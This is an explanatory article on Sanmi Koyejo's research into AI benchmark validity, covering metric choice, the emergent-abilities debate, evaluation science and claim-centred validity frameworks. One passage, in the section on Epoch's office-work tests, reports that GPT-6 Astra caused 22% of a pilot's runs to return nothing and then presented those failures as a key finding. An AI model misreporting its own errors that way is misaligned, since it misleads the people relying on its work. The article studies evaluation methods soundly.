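# Sanmi Koyejo on evaluation science and the validity of AI benchmarks

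## Benchmarks, metrics and Koyejo's work on metric choice, to 2024

Sanmi Koyejo is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how to test what AI systems can do, how to detect their failures, and how far to trust the resulting numbers. Most of those numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track the field's progress. Koyejo argues that a score is evidence for only some claims, and that AI testing should become a measurement science.

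Koyejo leads Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR), a lab he describes on his university page as one that "develops measurement-theoretic foundations for trustworthy AI systems". His Stanford profile also lists him as a co-founder of Virtue AI, which sells AI safety and security products to businesses. He therefore has a commercial interest in customers taking AI testing seriously, which is relevant to his argument that current testing falls short. He was already interested in measurement by 2021, when he taught at the University of Illinois. In the abstract of a talk at UC Irvine that year, *The Measurement and Mismeasurement of Trustworthy ML*, he called reliable measurement of failures "the first step toward building trustworthy learning machines".

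Suppose someone writes 1,000 addition problems to test whether a language model can do arithmetic. Each problem, such as 4,721 + 1,386, is an item. The metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number, and the items and metric together make a benchmark. One possible metric gives a point for the exact answer, 6,107, and nothing for any other answer, so 6,108 and 12 both score zero. Another gives a quarter of a point for each correct digit, so 6,108 scores three quarters of a point.

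A tester can directly measure a model's accuracy on four-digit addition. "Mathematical reasoning" is a construct, an abstract quality that testers have to infer because nobody can observe it. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation or use of a score, so the same score can be valid for one claim and worthless for another. A score of 95% on four-digit addition is good evidence that a model can add four-digit numbers but poor evidence that it reasons mathematically, since a pocket calculator would score 100%. Reliability is the consistency of a score across repeated measurements. A model that truly succeeds on 80% of such problems will usually score within 2.5 points of that figure on a fresh set of 1,000, but it can easily be 11 points off on a set of 50. A perfectly reliable score can still be invalid for a given claim. The calculator would score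 100% every time, but this would not show that it reasons mathematically.

### Metrics for yes-or-no decisions

Koyejo's early work on metrics began with classifiers that sort cases into two groups, such as patients with and without a disease. A confusion matrix shows four counts of such a classifier's results: sick patients flagged (true positives, TP), healthy patients flagged (false positives, FP), sick patients missed (false negatives, FN) and healthy patients not flagged (true negatives, TN). Accuracy is the share of patients classified correctly. If one patient in a hundred is sick, a classifier that flags nobody is 99% accurate but useless. For rare conditions, many researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which leaves out true negatives.

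In *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* (2014), Koyejo, Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues proved which classifier is best under any metric that is a ratio of weighted sums of the four counts. Koyejo, then in Stanford's psychology department, and Natarajan contributed equally. For every such metric, the best classifier flags a patient if η, the probability that the patient is sick given everything known about them, exceeds a threshold, and only the threshold depends on the metric.

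The thresholds follow from the effect of flagging one more patient, whose probability of disease is η. The flag is right with probability η and wrong with probability 1 − η, so it raises expected accuracy when η is above 1/2. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of sick patients and the number flagged. One more flag adds 2η to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 when 2η is larger than F1, which means η is above F1/2. The optimal threshold is therefore half the highest attainable F1.

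| Metric | What it rewards | Best threshold on η |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases classified correctly | 1/2 |
| F1 | Balance of precision and recall | Half the best attainable F1 |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly positive | The best attainable precision |
| Recall | Share of positive cases caught | 0 (flag everyone) |
| AM measure | Average of the success rates in the two groups | The share of positive cases in the population |

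Suppose two clinics use the same model, and the best attainable F1 is 0.6. The clinic that maximizes accuracy sends home a patient with a 40% probability of disease, while the one that maximizes F1 calls the same patient back because its threshold is 0.3.

Koyejo and his coauthors checked the theorem on artificial data with ten possible inputs, which allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different classifiers. They searched all of them, and the best ones matched the thresholds the theorem predicts. In practice nobody knows the best attainable F1 in advance, so one of their two algorithms splits the data, estimates the probabilities on one part, and tries out thresholds on the other. They proved that this procedure converges on the best attainable score as data accumulate, provided the probability estimates converge on the true probabilities. The proof covers only the limit of unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee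 a near-optimal score for a hospital with 300 patient records.

Six years later Koyejo considered this side of the problem mostly solved. "We can pretty much do any function of the confusion matrix," he said in an interview for TWIML AI's *Metric Elicitation and Robust Distributed Learning with Sanmi Koyejo* (2020). The next question was which function to pick, and his answer, in work from 2019 onward with Gaurush Hiranandani and others, was metric elicitation. Most doctors cannot write down a formula for how they trade missed diagnoses against false alarms, but they can compare two classifiers and say which they prefer. The researcher asks for a series of such comparisons, a procedure TWIML AI likened to an eye exam, and infers the metric from the answers.

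For example, suppose a doctor thinks a missed case is *w* times as bad as a false alarm, without knowing *w*. Classifier A misses 10 patients and raises 100 false alarms; classifier B misses 20 and raises 40. If the doctor prefers A, then 10*w* + 100 must be less than 20*w* + 40, so *w* is above 6. If A instead raised 160 false alarms and the doctor switched to B, *w* would be below 12. These two answers place *w* between 6 and 12, and further questions would narrow the range. By the threshold result, the best rule flags a patient when η exceeds 1/(1 + *w*), which is between about 8% and 14%.

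The method assumes that the expert's preferences are stable and fit the chosen form. A doctor who weighs a missed diagnosis differently in a child than in an adult does not have a single *w*. Koyejo also applied the idea to fairness, where choosing a metric means choosing how to treat groups of people. In the abstract of a talk at the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, he described eliciting preferences from "an expert or an expert panel" to build a measure of group fairness. With elicitation, people who know the consequences of the errors choose the metric, and their choice is explicit enough for others to dispute.

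### Emergent abilities

In 2023 Koyejo brought the same concern with metrics to a public dispute about large language models. These models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. On most tasks they improve smoothly with size, but on some, researchers had seen scores stay near zero and then jump. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) gives the example of three-digit addition. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 failed at it, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could do it, as could a second model, LaMDA, at 68 billion. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating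 from small models. People concerned with AI safety took note because a dangerous ability might also appear with little warning.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many of the apparent leaps in models' abilities came from the metric used to measure them. Rylan Schaeffer, a graduate student, conceived the project and ran the experiments; Koyejo supervised. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024).

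The argument starts from the observation that a model's average error per token falls smoothly as the model grows. In the paper's illustration, the per-token loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token) follows a power law in the number of parameters, so the probability *p* of getting a token right climbs gradually toward 1. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰, while the expected number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − *p*).

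| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls with each row of the table. Exact-match accuracy is near zero at first, then jumps from about one in three to nine in ten as *p* rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. At *p* = 0.5 the model gets about one answer in a thousand fully right, so it will score zero on a 100-item benchmark nine times out of ten, and readers will conclude that it lacks the ability. The paper acknowledges that tokens are not really independent, but its curves still look much like the published ones.

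They tested the idea in three ways. They began with the GPT-3 family, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Scored by exact match, the models showed the familiar jump in performance when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the answer, and performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems to measure accuracy more finely, and found that every model, even the smallest, scored above chance on exact match.

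Koyejo and his coauthors had only published results for other model families, so they turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from hundreds of researchers. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, over 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade (1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option, 0 otherwise). That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often each metric is used. If those two are the usual metrics for tasks with a definite right answer, most leaps would appear under them whatever the cause. A comparison on LaMDA is better evidence because it holds the task fixed. When the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's performance leaped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score,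 the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, the leaps disappeared.

They also raised the possibility that some jumps are due to chance, given the number of ways to combine at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. The paper puts the number of combinations at roughly a million. Its figures multiply to only 88,000, but that is still enough that some will show a jump by chance.

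For the last test, they deliberately produced the appearance of emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improve smoothly in average error, but when they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. Transformers that classify handwritten characters showed the same pattern when a sequence counted as correct only if every character was right. These tests show that a metric can create a leap, but not that a metric created any particular leap in a language model.

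Koyejo and his coauthors claim fairly little in the paper. They write that language models may well have emergent abilities and that some earlier reports "appear to be mirages". Schaeffer went further in public. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he said of artificial general intelligence, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Nothing in the paper's three tests supports such a forecast. Koyejo was more careful. He told Quanta Magazine that the bolder reports of emergence reflect "the way we choose to measure" no less than the models' behavior, and he described the alternative as giving partial credit, asking, "How well does it predict the first digit?" He also discussed the paper in the TWIML AI podcast episode *Are Emergent Behaviors in LLMs an Illusion?* (2024), which again used arithmetic as an example.

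### The replies

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), answered that exact correctness is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. He argued that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would be little help in judging whether the model can add. The table above supports his point for users who need all ten tokens right, since going from 0.9 to 0.99 turns an unusable tool into a usable one. Schaeffer and his co-authors had granted that the best metric depends on what people prefer. Exact match therefore suits the claim that a model can do a user's sums, while edit distance suits the claim that a family of models is getting better at sums. The mistake is to take a sudden jump in exact match as evidence that the models' underlying improvement was also sudden.

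Wei's other objection is harder to settle by choosing a metric. A smooth substitute is valuable if it helps researchers predict the score they care about, and he had seen no substantial evidence that it does. He also pointed to cases where smoother metrics still change abruptly: on a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a kink, and some BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University similarly told Quanta Magazine that "these abilities are still unpredictable", in the sense that the paper does not explain how to tell in advance which metrics will jump, or when.

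The most direct experimental challenge came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 datasets against pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting its training text. On eight datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions (MMLU and C-Eval) and two of math word problems, scores stayed at chance for models of every size until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. When they rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, the turning point stayed at the same loss.

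Du and colleagues also criticized the LaMDA test. On four-option questions, a model that always picks option A with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always spreads its probability evenly has 0.75 (lower is better). Neither has learned anything about the questions, so a smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 looks like progress even though the model has become no better at answering them. Du and colleagues estimated that only the largest LaMDA model beat the chance level on the four tasks in question, but they had to guess how the earlier team had scaled its scores. If they are right, the best evidence from BIG-Bench is much weaker than it appeared.

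They found a bend in the curve, with scores climbing gradually past the threshold, rather than the near-instantaneous switch that had made emergence famous. They tried continuous metrics on only two of the four datasets, both multiple-choice, and the loss threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to a model trained on different text. But the bend is still enough to defeat extrapolation, because a researcher who had only the models with losses above the threshold would have predicted a flat line.

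### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Koyejo's group returned to the prediction problem the next year and found a cause that the 2023 argument had not covered. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced each step that turns a model's raw output on individual test questions into a score. Koyejo was the last of nine authors. The study used five families of openly available models, none above 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

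A language model gives some probability to every possible continuation of a question. The first score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct option, out of everything it might have written. The scorer then keeps only the answer options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Finally, accuracy records whether the correct option has the highest probability. For each question, the paper measures how closely the score at each stage tracked the computing power spent on training.

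On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the first quantity correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, only 40% of questions showed a correlation that strong, and converting to accuracy lowered the share again. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern, and the predicted ordering of the stages held in at least 82% of comparisons under each of three standard correlation measures.

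Scores lose most of their predictability at the rescaling step, where the probabilities of the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a model gives 0.4 to the correct answer on a question with four options. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model is right. If it all falls on one wrong option, the model is wrong. The correct answer has the same probability in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that probability would not determine the score. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because accuracy depends on which option has the highest probability on each question. The paper reports that as models grow, the probability of the wrong options tends to rise along with that of the correct one. This fits Du and colleagues' observation that a model can assign higher probability to all the options without getting better at telling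 them apart.

The result also qualifies the 2023 advice to replace multiple-choice scores that jump with a continuous metric such as the Brier score. In 2024 Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the Brier score did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the wrong options. A forecaster would have to model each wrong option on each question separately. The researchers left open whether this can work, because for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

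## 2025: the call for an evaluation science tied to real-world use

A hospital choosing a language model needs to know how the model will perform with its own doctors and patients, and a benchmark score is weak evidence of that. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argued that getting better evidence will take a science of testing, which the field does not yet have. They released the paper in March and published a nearly identical version in April in *The Bridge*, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of Berkeley led the work, and Koyejo is the ninth of ten authors, so the position is better described as one he shares than one he originated. He made a similar complaint in his own name that spring, writing in the abstract of a Stanford talk, *Beyond Benchmarks*,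 that static benchmarks face "fundamental efficiency, reliability, and real-world relevance challenges".

Weidinger and colleagues say a science needs theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results, findings that generalize beyond the test, and refinement over time. Suppose a tester suspects that a medical chatbot gives worse advice when patients describe their symptoms vaguely. She would state this as a hypothesis and test it with a procedure that gives another team the same result. She would then check whether the effect also appears with real patients, and revise the test if it doesn't. The paper contrasts this approach with quickly building benchmarks that everyone expects to be obsolete within months.

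They concede that generative AI is harder to test than most products. Developers deliberately leave its uses open, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure and encourages vague targets such as "general intelligence". The same input can produce different outputs. People also form relationships with chatbots over months, and testing a single exchange cannot reveal the risks. The paper therefore calls on testers to study how systems behave in particular settings, much as one might study an animal whose inner workings are unknown.

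### Lessons from medicines, thermometers and cars

According to the paper, testing made other products safer because it tracked real-world risks. Drug companies run staged preclinical tests to protect vulnerable patients, and aircraft designers run simulations before anyone flies. But some harms appear only once a product is in use. A trial of 5,000 people has about a one-in-five chance of including a case of a side effect that strikes one person in 20,000. Regulators therefore also collect reports of adverse events after approval. Reports to a US vaccine database helped researchers discover cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. This discovery led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17.

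An incident database for AI would probably miss more cases than a medical one, because a teenager with chest pain sees a doctor, while someone who believes a chatbot's wrong answer may never learn there was anything to report.

Weidinger and colleagues use the history of the thermometer to illustrate refinement, arguing that testers should compare several imperfect methods and expect their understanding of what they are measuring to change along the way. Early instrument makers could not check a thermometer against the true temperature, because they had no other way to measure it. Alcohol and mercury thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can still give different readings in between. These differences led researchers to find more reliable liquids, and trying to calibrate the instruments taught them more about temperature itself.

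The history of car safety shows how the target of an evaluation can change. Officials at first blamed drivers and introduced driving lessons, licenses and laws against drunk driving. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to seatbelts and to a car's "crashworthiness", for which manufacturers were responsible. European rules later widened crashworthiness to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. A 1950s test of driver skill could have been perfectly reliable without measuring the part of the problem that engineers could fix.

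The paper's third lesson is that good testing needs institutions, but its history is less careful here. It credits a 1938 law with creating the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then says the chemist Harvey Wiley ran his "Poison Squad" experiments there, feeding volunteers suspect food additives for years. Those experiments took place at the start of the twentieth century, as the title of the book it cites shows. Wiley worked in a government chemistry bureau that did not yet have the FDA's powers. The case still shows that long experiments need public money and staff, but Wiley's evidence came before the powerful regulator and helped create it.

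For cars, the paper cites the 1966 safety act and the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It quotes the campaigner Ralph Nader's 1985 claim that safety programs had saved more than 150,000 lives, and the agency's later estimate of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012. The second figure starts six years before the act, so the agency was not responsible for all of it. Nader also attributed much of the success to mandatory standards, active monitoring and the recall of millions of vehicles and tires, so testing was only one part of the system, and it was backed by law.

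### From deployment back to testing

AI testing had little of this connection to real-world use. The paper cites a review by Rauh and colleagues, which found that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for how people interact with the system and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. These figures predate the spread of AI agents, so they may not describe the field now.

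Weidinger and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which testers compare benchmark results with what happens after release and then change the benchmark. Suppose a coding model does well on a benchmark that runs each program and checks its output, but monitoring then reveals that users often misread the code and apply it wrongly. The benchmark correctly showed that the code worked, but it didn't measure how easily users could understand it. Testers can add a measure of legibility, see whether it predicts users' mistakes, and keep it only if it does. The last check is the important one because without it, the new measure would be an untested guess about what users need.

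Researchers need to measure some harms at several levels. For misinformation, they can check a model's factual accuracy from its output alone, but they have to study people to find out whether they believe a false claim, and platforms to learn how it spreads. A model could improve on the first measure and get worse on the second, for example by making fewer errors but stating them more persuasively.

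### Medical exams and medical work

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (JAMA, 2024), a systematic review led by Suhana Bedi at Stanford and co-authored by Koyejo, found that only 5% of 519 studies used data from real patient care. The largest group, 44.5%, tested medical knowledge, for instance with questions from licensing exams. Nearly all the studies (95.4%) measured accuracy, while 15.8% assessed fairness, bias or toxicity and 4.6% assessed deployment. An exam score leaves out much of the work of reading a patient's record, because exam questions supply the relevant facts that a doctor would have to find among old notes and contradictory entries.

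Bedi and a larger team, again including Koyejo, responded in 2025 with *MedHELM*, a set of tests organized around what clinicians do. With 29 clinicians, they listed 121 tasks in five categories, then assembled 35 benchmarks, 18 of them new, to cover the tasks. The nine models they tested scored 0.73 to 0.85 (out of 1) on writing clinical notes but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration and workflow, a difference that a single exam score would have hidden.

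MedHELM also used a panel of language models to rate free-text answers. The panel's ratings agreed with clinicians' at 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Clinicians agreed with one another at only 0.43, so the panel was about as good a rater as another clinician. The ratings still deserve less confidence than this suggests, because the clinicians often disagreed about what a good answer was. MedHELM's tasks are closer to practice, but it is still a set of benchmarks, and finding out whether patients do better would take a study in a clinic.

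### Live users and The Leaderboard Illusion

One remedy for stale test questions is to let the public write new ones. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), by Shivalika Singh, Koyejo and others, argued that the site's rules favored a few large companies. Developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

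Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each of 27 identical versions gets 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. On the Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, each score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score will on average be about 13 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models combined. To measure how much such data help, they fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena conversations. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the largest share.

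The Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its simulations of private testing were flawed. They invited every developer to submit more models, and said that a company that submits fewer than its rivals is not being treated unfairly. The calculation above partly supports them, since luck alone gives a fairly small advantage. If the versions really differ, choosing the one people like best is ordinary product development, provided the company releases that version. The reply is weaker on data, because an open invitation does not ensure that developers learn equally from the votes, and a model trained on Arena conversations may climb the ranking without improving elsewhere. Real users made the prompts more realistic, but developers still had an incentive to tune their models to the test.

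### Benchmark scores and office work

Newer evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and has been trying to automate its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from that work and judged the results by the standard Epoch sets for its employees. None of the models met it, including the two that ranked highest on the group's index of benchmark results. One of those two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had just set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A manager could use the index to see which models were ahead, but not to tell whether their work was good enough to use.

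In an earlier round, on older models, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that their output met 65% of the items on the grading list, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised such work from an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that checked only whether the experiment ran would have passed this work.

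This supports Weidinger and colleagues, with two reservations. The tasks come from a single research organization, and the results might differ at a law firm. Epoch also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. When solved tasks are removed, models will tend to fail all the tasks that remain, so the finding that no model met the standard partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks.

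Tests of real work can become benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. When the index appeared, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. The index has fixed tasks and a scoring rule like any other benchmark, but it measures something a client might want to know.

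### What rankings still do well

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks but still thinks they have worked. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) repeats the phrase and describes him as believing that benchmarks are broken but fixable. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test data away. Instead, they put it online and competed on it for years, which should have ruined it. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt tries to explain why the field advanced anyway.

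He answers that model rankings carry over between datasets, though accuracy scores don't, even when the datasets are similar. In an essay on the book, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he describes a test of this using ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs behind much of the progress of the 2010s. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

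Hardt thinks language models have weakened this defense. ImageNet-era researchers trained every model on the same data, but today's developers train on different, mostly undisclosed parts of the internet, so a worse model may score higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another difficulty. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average win rate against each rival over five tasks. Model A beats B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads with 60% to B's 40%. Then a weak model, C, is added. C loses to B on all five tasks. It also loses to A on the three tasks where A beat B, but beats A on the other two. B's average rises to 70% while A's stays at 60%, so B takes first place although neither model has changed.

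Koyejo draws a similar line in his essay *Compass and certificate*, where he writes that a benchmark can point researchers toward better models (a compass) without showing that any model is ready for use (a certificate). He cites Recht and colleagues (2019), who built new test sets for ImageNet and found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the models' ranking barely changed. He calls this a proof of possibility, and warns that training aimed at the test can disturb the ranking too. He also cites interviews that he, Hardy and other colleagues published in 2025. Academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people in product and policy work often judged the same kind of test inadequate for real decisions.

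On this view, much of the quarrel comes from using the same score as both a compass and a certificate, and the 2025 position paper is mostly about the certificate. Koyejo's essay explains more clearly than the paper why the difference matters. A research team that misreads a compass wastes its own training run, but when a regulator accepts a bad certificate, the harm falls on people who had no part in the test. In the Epoch result, the two models that led the index still fell short of the standard for employees, so their scores could not serve as a certificate.

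### Cost, speed and the choice of what to test

Evaluating language models is expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on A100 chips for open ones, even though Anthropic and Microsoft waived their charges. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. The HELM figure covers static questions and doesn't include clinicians, user studies or monitoring after release. Statistical methods that choose the most informative questions can reduce computing costs, but they do little to reduce the cost of observing people as they use a system.

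Speed may be a greater obstacle than money. Congress passed the 1966 act decades after the number of cars in the United States had grown tenfold. Epoch published results on Fable 5.1 on October 26, 2026, and sixteen days later its newsletter reported a record by Fable 5.2. An agency that took two years to validate a test would be certifying models that few people still used. Delay affects monitoring less because reports keep arriving as models change. Some norms can also spread without an agency. Weidinger and colleagues say the template for model cards, short documents that describe a model, led more developers to report results separately for different groups of people.

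Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks, and regulators can experiment less than companies can. Koyejo points out that a product team can run a pilot and watch what happens, while a regulator often has to act after the harm or demand public evidence beforehand from developers who will optimize for whatever the rule measures. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, by Bommasani, Arora, Koyejo and others, discusses risks for which the evidence is only partial, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. It suggests that policymakers respond to experts' disagreement about these risks by speeding up the production of evidence.

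Evaluators also have to decide which evidence to produce first. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that "evaluations are not neutral", because testing one issue takes resources from another and nobody can test every use. They suggest starting with high-risk fields such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable people. These priorities can conflict. A bank's credit model may involve more money and legal risk than a companion app used by lonely teenagers, and the paper offers no procedure for choosing between them. Koyejo's earlier work on metric elicitation could make part of the choice explicit by asking the people affected which errors they would rather accept. Elicitation would not settle whom to ask, however, and the claim-centered framework that he and others proposed two months later applies only after someone has decided what to claim about a system.

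## 2025: matching what is claimed about a model to what was tested

A hospital that has decided what it needs from a language model still has to judge whether a published score shows that the model can meet that need. *Measurement to Meaning* (May 2025) offers a procedure for judging this. Olawale Salaudeen and Anka Reuel led the paper, and Angelina Wang and Koyejo were its senior authors. Koyejo (2025) had already complained that people often use narrow benchmarks to test grand claims, such as a model having general intelligence, in *From Measurement to Meaning*, an invited talk at a workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference.

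The paper's main example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice biology, physics and chemistry questions written by specialists. GPQA is a measurement instrument, and running a model on it produces a measurement, such as 80% correct. The paper uses the term evaluation for an interpretation of that number, perhaps as skill at answering graduate-level science questions. Someone then bases a claim on the evaluation, such as that the model reasons like a scientist. Each step adds an assumption, so the claim can be wrong even if the number is right.

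Salaudeen, Reuel and their coauthors argue that people can validate a claim drawn from a test, but never the test itself. The idea goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, a flawed benchmark can still be useful if people draw only modest claims from it. Some psychometricians disagree, including Borsboom and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that validity does belong to the test, which is valid only if differences in the construct cause differences in the scores. Salaudeen and coauthors reject this definition because it leaves out the decisions that people base on scores.

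### Five kinds of validity

Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer customers' tax questions and has tested it on 300 of them. If all 300 concern income tax, the score lacks content validity for a claim about tax in general, because the test doesn't cover all the relevant material. The score has criterion validity if it tracks another result the company cares about, either a later one, such as the share of customers' returns that the tax office accepts (predictive validity), or an established measure taken at the same time, such as an accountancy exam (concurrent validity).

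External validity is how well the result holds in other conditions, for example with customers who leave out half the facts. Consequential validity depends on what happens when people act on the score. The company might dismiss its accountants too early, or the developer might train the chatbot on similar questions and neglect the rest of tax law.

If the company claims that the chatbot *understands* tax law, it also needs construct validity, which has three parts:

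- Structural validity means that the parts of the test relate to one another as theory predicts. If understanding tax law consists of finding the right rule and applying it, the results should show two related groups of questions.
- Convergent validity means that the scores agree with other tests of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of something else, such as the ability to recall published answers.

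### Choosing the evidence

To decide which kinds of validity need the most attention, the person using a score first asks whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or about a construct. If it is about a criterion, they ask whether the test measured that criterion. If it didn't, they ask whether the score supports the claim directly or only through a construct.

| What the claim is about | Example of a claim from a GPQA score | Most pressing kinds of validity |
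|---|---|---|
| The criterion that the test measured | The model will do well on similar multiple-choice questions | Content and external |
| A different criterion, predicted directly | The model will do well on a PhD qualifying exam | Criterion, with content and external |
| A different criterion, reached through a construct | The model reasons well, so it will diagnose patients correctly | Construct, with content and external |
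| A construct | The model is good at scientific reasoning | Construct above all, with the other four |

Direct prediction needs no theory. If Olympiad scores reliably predict scores on college linear algebra, a developer can use them for that purpose without knowing whether they reflect reasoning or pattern recognition. But a prediction that works across all models may help little in choosing among the best ones. Suppose GPQA and a qualifying exam correlate at 0.8 across all models, and GPQA scores vary only a quarter as much among the leading models. The same relationship would then give a correlation of about 0.3 among the leading models.

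An inference through constructs is weaker because each link loses information. To infer diagnostic accuracy from GPQA scores, one might assume that GPQA reflects scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning correlates with medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses. If each link were a correlation of 0.7 and nothing else connected GPQA scores to diagnostic accuracy, the two would correlate at only 0.7³, or about 0.34.

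### Three claims from GPQA

People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of GPQA's questions correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognized afterward. Skilled people from other fields managed 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. An early system based on GPT-4 scored 39%. Salaudeen, Reuel and their coauthors rated three claims someone might base on a high score, marking each kind of validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient. For brevity, they used only the evidence in GPQA's original paper.

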